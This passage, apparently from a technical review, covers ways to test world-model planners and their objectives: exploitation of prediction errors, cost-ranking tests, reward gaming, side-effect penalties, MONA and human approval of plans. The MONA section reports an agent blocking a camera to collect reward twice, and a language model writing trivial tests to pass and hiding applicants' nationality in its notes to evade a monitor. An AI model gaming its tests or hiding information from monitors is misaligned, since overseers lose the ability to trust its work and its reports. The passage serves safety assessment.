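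Stopping early saves computation but requires a separate stopping point for each agent and task. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) describes a Push-T planner that succeeded in 96% of attempts whether it ran 8 or 30 iterations. Across its other models and tasks, the sufficient budget ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full one. A budget that prevents exploitation on one task may be far too small on another. Stopping early also doesn't prevent bad plans that the planner finds in the first few iterations.

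### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Another approach is to make the planner avoid plans whose results f doesn't know. Engineers train several versions of f, called an ensemble, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Where the data are plentiful the versions should agree, and where the data are thin they should differ. The planner adds the disagreement to the cost:

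$$\text{penalised cost} = \text{cost} + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{H} u_t, \qquad u_t = \text{variance of the } M \text{ predictions at step } t$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a score of this form for planning. In the earlier example, the plan that passes close to the glass has a predicted cost of 2 and a true cost of 9, and the detour has a predicted cost of 5. If λ is 1 and the summed disagreement is 4 for the close pass and 0.5 for the detour, the totals are 6 and 5.5, so the planner takes the detour. But if every version of f has learned the same wrong position for the glass, the versions agree, the close pass gets no penalty, and the planner chooses it again.

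Such penalties first became common for training policies from fixed recordings. Khan and Šiljak (2026) summarise three of these methods in *Nothing to Disagree About*. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, LOMPO does the same in a latent space, and MOReL ends a rollout with a penalty once it enters an unknown region. They then tested whether disagreement predicts real errors in DINO-WM. They trained three predictors on Push-T and measured the distance in pixels between the block's predicted and true positions.

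For predictions one step ahead on familiar data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the real error. The correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout, which matters because a planner relies on rollouts. By the tenth step, unfamiliar actions, which a planner tends to exploit, made the real error 2.6 times as large but disagreement only 1.2 times as large.

Changes in the physics produced an even worse result. When the floor became slippery, the real error nearly tripled, but disagreement fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. This is probably because the predictors make almost no use of how the block has been moving. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one, to remove all sign of motion, changed the prediction error by only a few percent. Adding more predictors won't help if none of them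 uses the evidence that the floor is slippery.

The study covers one task, and its three predictors were trained for about 5% as many steps as the released model, so the exact levels could change with better predictors. However, the released model also did not account for the block's motion.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem in Dreamer-type models on simulated control tasks. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back to familiar latent states, where disagreement shrank even though the prediction had moved away from reality. When the familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the reward. For the arm, a rollout could begin with an untried fast swing and then drift into the latent states of an ordinary successful delivery.

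Researchers have adapted the method in several ways. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes five models as too few for long rollouts and uses 100, which is practical only if the models are small. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement to discard unreliable rollouts while training a Dreamer policy. They flag a predicted state if its disagreement is unusually high for that step, and drop the rollout if too many of its states are flagged. In a driving simulator, their agent drove 502 metres on average, against 391 for ordinary DreamerV3. Crash intensity rose roughly in proportion to the distance, from 2,449 to 3,064, so driving was not noticeably safer per metre. The agent also received a bonus for exploring uncertain situations, so the filter may not account for all of the extra distance.

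### Reading the actions back from the prediction

An inverse-dynamics model is a network that infers the action taken between two successive states. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) applies one to the predicted states of a plan. If the planned action is to move 5 cm right but the predicted states look like a movement of 2 cm, the planner adds the mismatch to the objective it minimizes. *ACID* reports better planning across four world models and six tasks.

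The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues corrects a weakness in this idea. Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions. If the arm moves 1 cm right five times, it ends up where it would after moving 5 cm once and then waiting. The two end states reveal the total movement but not the five separate actions. On Two-Room, a network that tried to infer the separate actions did no better than guessing their average, while a network that inferred the sum explained 96% of its variance. The round-trip check therefore compares only the sums:

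$$\text{checked cost} = \text{cost} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\| g(z_t, z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2$$

Here a_t is a block of five actions, s(a_t) is their sum, and g is the network that estimates the sum from the predicted states. Training g took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and the check added at most 3.1% to planning time on those tasks. The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without correcting the faulty data. With MPPI on JEPA-WM, it raised success from 56% to 94%.

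The check can make an already sound planner worse. Success fell from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on Push-T and from 100% to 92% for DINO-WM on PointMaze. An assessor should measure the adversarial rate first and recommend the check only if the rate is high. The evidence for both the rate and the check comes from the group that invented them, which also ran the rival methods, so a test by another group would be useful.

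A more basic limit for safety is that the check only tests whether the predicted motion fits the planned actions. If f correctly predicts where the gripper goes but wrongly predicts that the glass stays upright, g can still recover the right movement from the predicted states, and the plan passes. Pham and Bera's remedy has a similar gap. It also compares the goal with numbers, such as positions, decoded from the final predicted states, but those states still come from f and may be wrong. Combined with a new optimiser and a network that suggests starting plans, this added comparison raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%.

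### Using the model to judge plans

CriticJEPA, the system by Liu and colleagues described earlier, reduces exploitation by searching less. A trained network proposes the plans, and the world model is used mainly to choose among them.

To see why this might help, they gave one world model three kinds of plans for the same 300 maze states, eight of each kind per state, and ran all the plans in the simulator.

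| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and real error | Model picked the best of eight | Real error of the plan it picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Trained proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model did no better than chance on plans from its own long searches. It did clearly better than chance on plans that had not been optimised against it. The recorded movements were the easiest to rank but weren't aimed at the current goal, so even the ones the model picked ended far from that goal.

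On the full maze task, the original planner succeeded in 68% of attempts. Choosing among the network's proposals raised this to 79%, and improving each proposal with five gradient steps raised it to 89%. Planning with those five steps also took 26 times less computation. Twenty steps worked slightly worse than two, which again suggests that long optimisation causes the problem.

The proposal network learns from recordings, so it may never suggest a way around the glass on the left if the recordings don't contain one. On Cube, a single proposal succeeded every time without the world model scoring it, so good results there are weak evidence of how well the world model predicts. CriticJEPA succeeded only 23% of the time on the hardest version of Push-T, though this was more than twice the original planner's rate.

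### How replanning hides the problem

Most benchmarks count an attempt as a success if the agent eventually reaches the goal, so their results don't show whether the first plan worked or the agent succeeded only after replanning.

With replanning on Wall, CEM succeeded in 88% of attempts without the round-trip check and 89% with it, so a benchmark that allows replanning would show almost no difference. Without replanning, it succeeded in 54% of attempts without the check and 66% with it. The standard Wall settings also stop each search after ten iterations, just before the plans start to get worse, so an assessor who saw only the 88% would not know what happens if somebody later raises the limit to 30. On Cube, the problem was visible even with replanning, because the check raised success from 70% to 81%.

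For tasks with irreversible steps, such as carrying a plate past the glass, the first plan's success rate is the more relevant figure. An assessor can get it from existing logs if the developer saved the result of each planning round.

### When there is no simulator

The full test is hard to run on a real robot. Fifty problems with thirty plans each require 1,500 runs, and the assessor must return the arm, the plates and the glass to the same places before each one. At two minutes per run, this takes 50 hours. Executing only the plans from iterations 5, 10, 20 and 30 cuts the total to 200 runs but may miss the best iteration. As in the tests of single actions, the assessor should repeat some runs and use a plastic glass.

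In a simulator that models the glass as a solid block, a plan that would spill the water may count as solved. Using another learned world model as the simulator is riskier, since it may share the errors of f. A plan also counts as solved if it reaches the goal, even if it knocks objects over on the way, so an assessor should count broken rules separately.

This test is mostly impossible for the agent that runs a company, because nobody can return customers and competitors to an earlier state and try another plan. An assessor can still compare predictions with results as they arrive, and a growing gap is a warning. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test, the gap between the predicted and observed next state doubled while the ensemble's disagreement fell. But this warning comes only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action was signing a contract.

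## Testing whether the objective captures what people want

A plan can turn out exactly as the world model f predicted and still do harm if the cost function gave a good score to an outcome nobody wants. An assessor therefore has to test the cost function separately from the model's predictions. The evidence in this section comes mostly from simulated robots and mazes, with a few results from real robot arms and language models.

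### Three ways to state a goal

The arm's designer can supply a photograph of the cleared table, train a network to score outcomes as people would, or write the objective's terms by hand. The comparison table shows how each option would treat the glass if f correctly predicted everything the camera can see.

| Event | Distance to a goal picture | Learned reward | Hand-written penalty for tipping |
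|---|---|---|---|
| The glass tips over in view | A small rise in cost | Depends on whether the labelled examples included spills | The full penalty |
| The glass tips over behind the plates | No change | No change | No change without another sensor |
| The glass slides 10 cm and stays upright | A small rise in cost | Probably no change | No change |
| Somebody moved the glass before the arm started | The arm gains by moving it back to its place in the photograph | Probably no change | No change |

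The cost rises only slightly in the first row because it is calculated over the whole picture. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives a typical formula, which averages the squared difference over 256 patches. If the spill changes four patches and each plate also covers four, spilling the water raises the cost about as much as forgetting one plate.

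In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) describe further weaknesses of this distance. It accepts only pictures as goals, and it treats goals the model rates as unlikely the same as likely ones. Their planner instead estimates how likely the goal is given the actions. On a real robot arm, it completed 85 of 100 trials when given a goal picture, while planning with the distance completed 60. With typed instructions, the new planner completed 94. An instruction can mention the glass, but these results are not evidence that the arm would meet a condition such as "without spilling".

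Hand-written terms are the easiest to read, but they often rely on crude signs of success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions robots whose reward depends on coloured pixels in part of a camera image. A rule that recognises plates by their white pixels would also mistake a white napkin for a plate.

### Does the cost rank plans correctly?

A planner needs a cost that puts plans in the right order. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, define two tests of this. For the first, Plan-Real Spearman, the assessor takes a start and a goal, draws 64 random plans from CEM's initial bell curves and computes each plan's latent cost. The assessor then executes the plans in a simulator, measures the real cost of the state each one reaches, and compares the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. Without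 ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of plans and d_i is the difference between plan i's two ranks. The final score is the average over 30 pairs of start and goal. The second test, CEM-stage Spearman, makes the same comparison during a search, using the random candidates at the beginning, the candidates halfway through and the 30 best at the end.

In an example with invented numbers, the real cost is the plate's distance from the tray in centimetres, plus 50 if the glass tips over.

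| Plan | Latent cost | Real cost | Latent rank | Real rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.11 | 52 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wide detour | 0.14 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast swing | 0.20 | 58 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Low drag | 0.31 | 65 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Straight push | 0.45 | 71 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, which looks excellent, but the planner chooses the close pass and spills the water. If the cost had swapped the two worst plans instead, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the planner would take the detour. An assessor should therefore report the real cost of the top-ranked plan along with the correlation.

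The choice of real cost matters just as much. Without the 50 points for the glass, the real costs would be 2, 4, 8, 15 and 21, and the correlation would be 1. On Push-T, Wang, Zuo and colleagues measured the real cost as the distance from the goal in position, angle and velocity. A high correlation there is evidence only that the objective tracks progress towards the goal, because the measure doesn't include damage along the way.

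After one pass through the training data, an ordinary LeWorldModel had a correlation of 0.28 on random Push-T plans. Adding two training tasks in which the network had to infer actions raised the correlation to 0.41 and the success rate from 49% to 93%. Probes read positions from both models about equally well, so they would not have revealed the difference. But a version with only one of the extra tasks had a correlation of 0.42 and succeeded 64% of the time, so the correlation doesn't fully predict success.

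During the search, the improved model's correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.25 halfway through and to −0.01 among the last 30 plans. By then its cost did not indicate which plan was best. This is harmless if all 30 plans are good, but it is a problem if half of them pass too close to the glass.

Random plans can also have outcomes too similar to rank. On Cube, most of them never touched the cube, and in some groups 63 of the 64 plans had the same real cost. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a similar problem in scenes where plans typically moved the object by less than three pixels. To test how the cost scores collisions with the glass, the assessor again has to include deliberate ones.

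A low correlation may come from the cost or from f. As before, applying the cost to pictures of the real outcomes separates the two. *CARE-WM* (2026) did this on Push-T and found a correlation of about 0.91 with the physical cost for two models. The correlation weakened when the models had to predict the outcome, which suggests the problem was in f. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* measured regret among the planner's final candidates, on a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 a random one. On Push-T, using real pictures lowered regret only from 0.58 to 0.53, which suggests the problem was mostly in the cost. On PointMaze, it lowered regret from 0.61 to 0.06, which suggests the problem was mostly in f. The two papers tested different models and different sets of plans, so an assessor should repeat the comparison on the agent in question.

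### Goals that require a detour

Scoring plans by their distance to a goal image can penalize detours, as it did when V-JEPA 2-AC had to move a cup given only one goal photograph. The same problem arises in Two-Room when the goal is nearby but behind a wall.

In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) could read the agent's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latent state, but the planner reached only 1.7% of the goals in one Two-Room test. The part of the latent state that encodes position made up less than 1% of the squared distance used to score plans. Scoring plans on that part alone raised success to 90.8%, while a much larger search with the full distance reached only 2.5%.

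They then trained a small network to estimate how many time steps separate two states in the recordings, and had the planner minimise this estimate. On their main test, the success rate rose from 7.0% to 96.7%. For the arm, minimising this estimate would favour detours that operators had often made, but would not discourage spills, since knocking over a glass takes no extra time.

Other evidence on detours is less consistent. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested whether goals behind the wall cause more failures than equally distant goals in the same room. A pre-registered effect did not replicate on another checkpoint of the model.

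*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) tests planning methods on a deceptive version of Two-Room with a distant door. The best latent cost, including versions with a learned value, succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, while a method that set waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well, so waypoints may not need a sophisticated planner. A single cost can sometimes work too. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, a learned value nearly solved Two-Room at a horizon of 25 steps, and Li and colleagues reported a similar result, but the start and goal positions differ between these tests.

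Vesessook and Yang also found a simpler fault, in which a planner may score the state ten steps ahead but replan after three, so it never reaches the state it scored. Scoring the state at the end of the executed steps fixed the failures on Push-T and the ordinary Two-Room task. An assessor can check this setting in the code before attributing a failure to the model.

### Rewards that a planner or policy can game

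A learned reward can match people's judgements closely and still fail once a planner searches against it. Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested this in *Goodhart in the Planner* with a simulated arm that had to open a drawer. One of them compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores. Excluding ties, these judgements agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward network on the comparisons and gave it to a planner.

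A policy that imitated demonstrations opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. The planner started from this policy. At every step, it tried 256 variations of the policy's plan and averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. The drawer opened in 20 of 20 runs when the weights were nearly equal, but in none when the planner strongly favoured the variations with the highest predicted rewards. These runs used the true simulator, so the failure came from the reward rather than from errors in a learned dynamics model. The effect persisted when the planner used a learned model.

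Bakshi and Bose also prove how much of the predicted gain is certain to be real:

$$\text{real gain} \ge \text{predicted gain} - \sigma s, \qquad s = \sqrt{N/k - 1}$$

σ is the spread of the reward's errors across the candidates, and the formula for s applies when the planner chooses at random among the best k of N plans. If 256 plans have predicted rewards with a spread of 10 and errors with a spread of 3, choosing among the best half gives a predicted gain of about 8. In that case s is 1, so the real gain is at least 5. Choosing only the best plan raises the predicted gain to about 28, but it also raises s to 16, so the worst case is a loss of 20.

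To use this result, an assessor can have people rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates, estimate σ from the rankings and limit the search based on that estimate. Limiting the search this way kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's score in the drawer task and a second task. The method can't detect a bias that the rankers share with the reward. For example, if nobody looks at the glass when comparing clips, the estimate of σ will not include spills.

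A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can also provide the reward. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot this way, the predicted reward rose but the robot never completed the task. The vision-language model often counted picking up the object as success. They reduced the problem by adjusting the model's instruction using a few demonstrations, weighting false successes 100 times as heavily as missed ones.

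When a policy trains inside a world model, both the outcome and the reward are predictions. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) trained a robot policy in a learned video model that also predicted the reward. After the first round, the policy had learned to move in front of a cube instead of grasping it, because the model mispredicted that movement. The researchers then collected real attempts and retrained the model on them, and the policy's grasps became more precise.

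A reward model can be highly accurate and still give many of its rewards to failures. The success classifier in *GroundedDream* (2026) classified 468 of 500 simulated attempts correctly, or 93.6%. Suppose a classifier accepts every success but also 6% of failures, and only 10% of attempts succeed. Then the accepted failures make up 5.4% of all attempts and receive about a third of the rewards. Training can increase that share by making the accepted failures more common.

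*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), which trained agents for a ten-player battle game, found no way to detect such exploitation from inside the learned model. An assessor should therefore compare an agent's success in the model with its real success throughout training. The assessor should also count each kind of harm separately, because in *CriticHack* (2026) a robot's real success rate rose under a visual reward while one kind of failure became more common.

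### Goals that generalise wrongly

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right in every training situation. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

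In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then offered each agent two objects at a time, in 276 combinations. The choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second.

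These agents were simple policies without a world model, so the result applies most directly to Dreamer-style policies. A goal-picture planner receives its goal at run time, but a learned reward or value in its cost function could generalise wrongly in a similar way. If every fragile object in the arm's training was a tall glass, the arm may have learned to avoid tall objects. An assessor can test this by making the arm choose between a route past a tall plastic cup and one past a low glass bowl.

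*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on situations where the intended goal and its substitute call for different actions. This requires a reward that is reliable in those situations. A world model could generate the situations, but if it has never learned that bowls break, it can't generate ones that depend on a bowl breaking.

### Penalties for side effects

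Designers can't list everything that an agent should leave alone. Attainable utility preservation avoids the list by penalising changes in what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

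R is the task reward, and each i is an auxiliary goal, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing.

Suppose the arm's auxiliary goals are serving water, worth 10 if it does nothing now, and stacking plates, worth 8. Sweeping through the glass earns a task reward of 6 but reduces the value of serving water to 0. A detour earns 5 and reduces the value of stacking plates to 7.5. With λ = 1, the sweep scores 5.4 and the detour 5.0, so the arm spills the water. With λ = 3, the scores are 4.3 and 4.9, so it takes the detour. Above λ = 180, doing nothing scores best.

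The method avoided side effects in small grid worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended it to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single random goal prevented many side effects there and reduced performance modestly.

It has several known failures:

- If no auxiliary goal depends on the glass, breaking it costs nothing.
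- Delayed harm can escape the penalty. If the arm sets the glass rolling, it could still catch it, so both values barely change. If it then does nothing, the formula compares doing nothing with itself, and the penalty is zero as the glass falls.
- The penalty also applies to improvements, so the arm pays for making other tasks easier.
- Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to do the work while keeping its own abilities unchanged. An arm can't do this, but the agent that runs a company might.

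### Short-term training with human approval

Some reward gaming takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for this by training the agent on immediate results and adding a person's judgement of longer-term effects. MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the first expression below, and MONA for the one that maximises the second:

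$$\text{ordinary: } r(s,a) + V(s') \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The agent learns V(s′), the expected reward after the next state, from what happens. For the approval r^A, an overseer who hasn't seen the outcome estimates how useful the action will be later. The equivalent change to the TD-MPC2 score would be to look one step ahead and replace V with r^A.

In one of the three MONA experiments, an agent pushed blocks in a grid world, and a camera was supposed to stop the reward after one block. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera and collect the reward twice. Under MONA, obstructing the camera earned no immediate reward and no approval, so the agent collected the reward only once.

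The other experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, so it earned high measured reward even though its code did badly on better tests. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In the second, ordinary training taught the model to evade a monitor by hiding information about loan applicants' nationality in its notes, and MONA did not.

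MONA worked even when the overseer's approval was somewhat unreliable, but multi-step gaming could return when approval depended on the action's real outcome. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from gaming a single step, for example by misleading the overseer about the action it proposes. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to reduce performance, because the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

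## Reading the agent's predictions and plans

An assessor can measure a planner's errors over hundreds of simulated cases, but someone overseeing a robot arm faces one case at a time and wants to know what the agent predicts will happen before the arm moves. An explicit planner has already computed that prediction, but only as lists of numbers. The evidence on how well people can read these predictions comes from simulated control tasks and a puzzle game, while the evidence on the hardest part of the problem comes from language models.

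### Turning predictions into pictures

Engineers usually train the decoder, which turns latent states into pictures, after freezing the world model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) notes that a picture can be wrong because the encoder, the dynamics model or the decoder failed, and that later stages pass on earlier mistakes. *LePlanner* (2026) separates these causes by comparing three pictures of the same moment: the real frame, the real frame after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. If the first two differ, the encoder lost information or the decoder drew the picture incorrectly. If the second and third differ, the dynamics model made a wrong prediction. In one Two-Room example, the first two pictures matched closely, but the third showed the agent stuck at the dividing wall when the real agent had gone through the door. The comparison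 needs the real frame, so an overseer can use it to check logs but not to check a plan in advance.

Decoders can also leave things out or make them up. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes rollouts on Push-T in which objects irrelevant to the task had almost completely vanished. In a block-lifting task, such objects were either missing or in the wrong place, and the paper suggests that the decoder may have invented the misplaced ones. A passer-by's hand is likewise irrelevant to the arm's task. *V-JEPA 2* deliberately uses a simple decoder that draws one frame at a time, to make it more useful for interpreting rollouts. But even a simple decoder may be unable to draw a spill if its training data contained none.

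A plausible picture is weak evidence that the plan is good. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested a two-level planner built on LeWorldModel and found that predicted states decoded into plausible scenes even though control failed. The paper concludes that the fault more likely lay in the high-level planning, the timing or the choice of subgoals than in a loss of visual information.

Software can point an overseer to suspicious parts of a prediction. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted state is from any state that could follow the current one. On two navigation tasks, the network detected impossible predictions with an AUROC of up to 0.80, and it could mark the affected patches of the image. In long rollouts, the most suspicious fifth of the patches contained over 80% of the error. But this detector doesn't take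 the action as input, so it can flag a wall that dissolves but not a glass that is predicted to stay upright when the planned swing would knock it over. A second detector that did use the action added little in these simulators.

### Reading one fact at a time

A probe on the predicted z can raise an alarm about a particular fact, such as a hand near the tray, so the overseer doesn't have to spot it in a picture. Some facts are harder to read this way. Maes and colleagues probed three kinds of world model on Cube and found that all of them represented the block's orientation poorly. A probe may therefore miss a glass that is starting to tip, because its orientation changes first.

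What a probe can find depends on what the model had to predict in training. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They scored probes on a scale where 1 is a perfect reading and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Probes for stiffness scored about 0 on a model that received touch readings as input but never had to predict them, and 0.43 on a model that predicted touch readings without receiving them. Adding a force sensor to the arm may therefore do little to help an overseer unless the engineers also train f to predict the sensor's readings.

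A fact that a probe can read may still have no effect on the model's predictions, or the wrong effect. Tan and colleagues modified one model to make physical properties easier to read. Probes then read the drag of gliding objects almost perfectly, but the model predicted that more drag would make them slide further. In an unmodified model, by contrast, probes read drag only weakly, but the predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate. If a probe's output indicates that the glass is full, the overseer still has to check whether emptying the glass changes the prediction and the plan.

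The predictions may have little effect on what the agent does. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared rollouts with encoded real outcomes on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards with inaccurate rollouts. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the rank correlation between reward and rollout accuracy was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its dynamics model alone. Reward fell sharply for the camera-based versions on two of the three tasks, so the removed networks had been compensating for poor predictions. Decoded rollouts of such an agent show only part of what determines its actions. LeWorldModel has no such networks, so its choices depend directly on its predictions.

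### Asking a person to approve the plan

Before the arm moves, the system could draw the chosen path over the camera picture, show the decoded predictions beside it, and wait for a person to approve the plan. This check works best when the objective is bad. If f correctly predicts that the plate will knock over the glass, but the cost function gives the spill little weight, the person can see the spill in the predicted pictures and reject the plan. The check works poorly when the prediction is wrong, as with the adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues studied, because the pictures then show no problem.

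An assessor can measure how much protection approval gives by mixing known bad plans with ordinary ones and counting how many of the bad plans the overseer rejects. The assessor should count plans whose predicted pictures show the harm separately from plans whose pictures don't. Otherwise, the overall rejection rate could look good just because the harm was visible in most of the bad plans tested.

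Timing also limits human review. V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan each action, which would give a person time to look at the plan. But with a horizon of one step, the plan would show the gripper moving only a few centimetres, and the person would learn little about whether the route passes the glass. If a planner replans several times a second, a person can't approve each plan, so only an automatic filter could check every action. Each new search may also replace the plan that the person approved. One compromise is for the person to approve a corridor extending 5 cm around the planned path. The arm could replan freely inside the corridor but would need new approval before leaving it.

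If a planner works at several levels, people could approve its subgoals, which are far fewer than its actions. But a picture of a subgoal might leave out a moving hand, as H-JEPA's higher levels could, so an overseer would need separate probes for each level, like those Zhang and colleagues trained.

### How well plans forecast behaviour

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much an agent's plan reveals about what it will do. Their agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. MuZero and a newer agent called Thinker planned with a world model. DRC had no world model but behaved as if it planned, for example by playing better when given more time to compute. IMPALA was an ordinary policy. For each agent, the researchers trained another network to forecast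 the agent's next five actions, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right.

Forecasts for MuZero based only on the board and the current action were correct 40% of the time. Adding the line of play that its search had visited most raised accuracy to 87%. Forecasts for Thinker improved by a similar amount, while adding the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved forecasts for those agents only moderately.

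The researchers also coloured a random empty square blue and forecast whether the agent would step on it within five moves. Plans improved these forecasts, but activations did not, probably because the blue square didn't affect the reward and the agents ignored it. A glass that nobody included in the arm's reward is like the blue square, because it doesn't affect the reward either. Plans could show whether the agent would step on the blue square because the researchers had trained the world models to reproduce the whole board. An ordinary MuZero doesn't predict the board, so its plans would show the intended moves but not what happens to the glass.

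For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also ran the policy forward in a separate world model. With an accurate model, this gave better forecasts than the plans of MuZero and Thinker did. An assessor can therefore forecast the behavior of an agent that shows no plan, if someone can build a good model of its surroundings. When the researchers made the world models less accurate, forecasts of actions generally suffered less when they came from plans than from simulation. This is plausible, since a plan shows what the agent will try even when it is wrong about the result. Neither method was clearly better at forecasting the blue square. An overseer reading a plan made with a bad f might foresee the arm's swing but not the spill.

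These results all come from one game. The forecaster was also a neural network trained on up to 50,000 examples, so the 87% is not an estimate of how well a person would forecast from the same plan.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Many capable agents show no plan. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its choices contain a model of its environment, which an outsider can recover without looking inside the agent.

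The theorem concerns an agent that receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A fixed procedure then gives an estimate P̂ with

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

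In this procedure, an assessor asks the agent either-or questions. Suppose the glass is plastic, the arm can set it upright again, and the assessor wants to know how often a certain fast swing tips it over. The agent can succeed by pressing the left button and then making the swing 50 times with at most r tips, or by pressing the right button and then getting more than r tips in 50 swings. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. If the true probability of a tip is 30%, "more than 14" is more likely than "at most 14" (55% against 45%), but "at most 15" is more likely than "more than 15" (57% against 43%). As r increases, the best possible agent therefore switches from the right button to the left at r = 15, which gives an estimate of 15/50, or 0.3. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

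With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for P = 0.5 and about 0.021 for P = 0.01. The second bound is about twice P, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still have no knowledge of a rare hazard. To bring the bound for P = 0.01 down to half of P, the agent would need to handle goals with about 880 sub-goals.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

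- The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities don't change.
- The agent can observe the full state and acts without randomness.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.

A real glass violates the last assumption, because the arm cannot restore it once it breaks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible harm, the kind an overseer most needs to foresee. The procedure also requires the agent to pursue whatever goal it is given. An agent with a different aim could mislead the overseer through the buttons it presses.

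Richens and colleagues also prove that the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities. The theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan, either. In their experiments, which had 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

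*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5, and to agents that see only part of the state. The error bound is looser, at about 0.121 for P = 0.5 and 0.049 for P = 0.01 with 50 trials and δ = 0.1.

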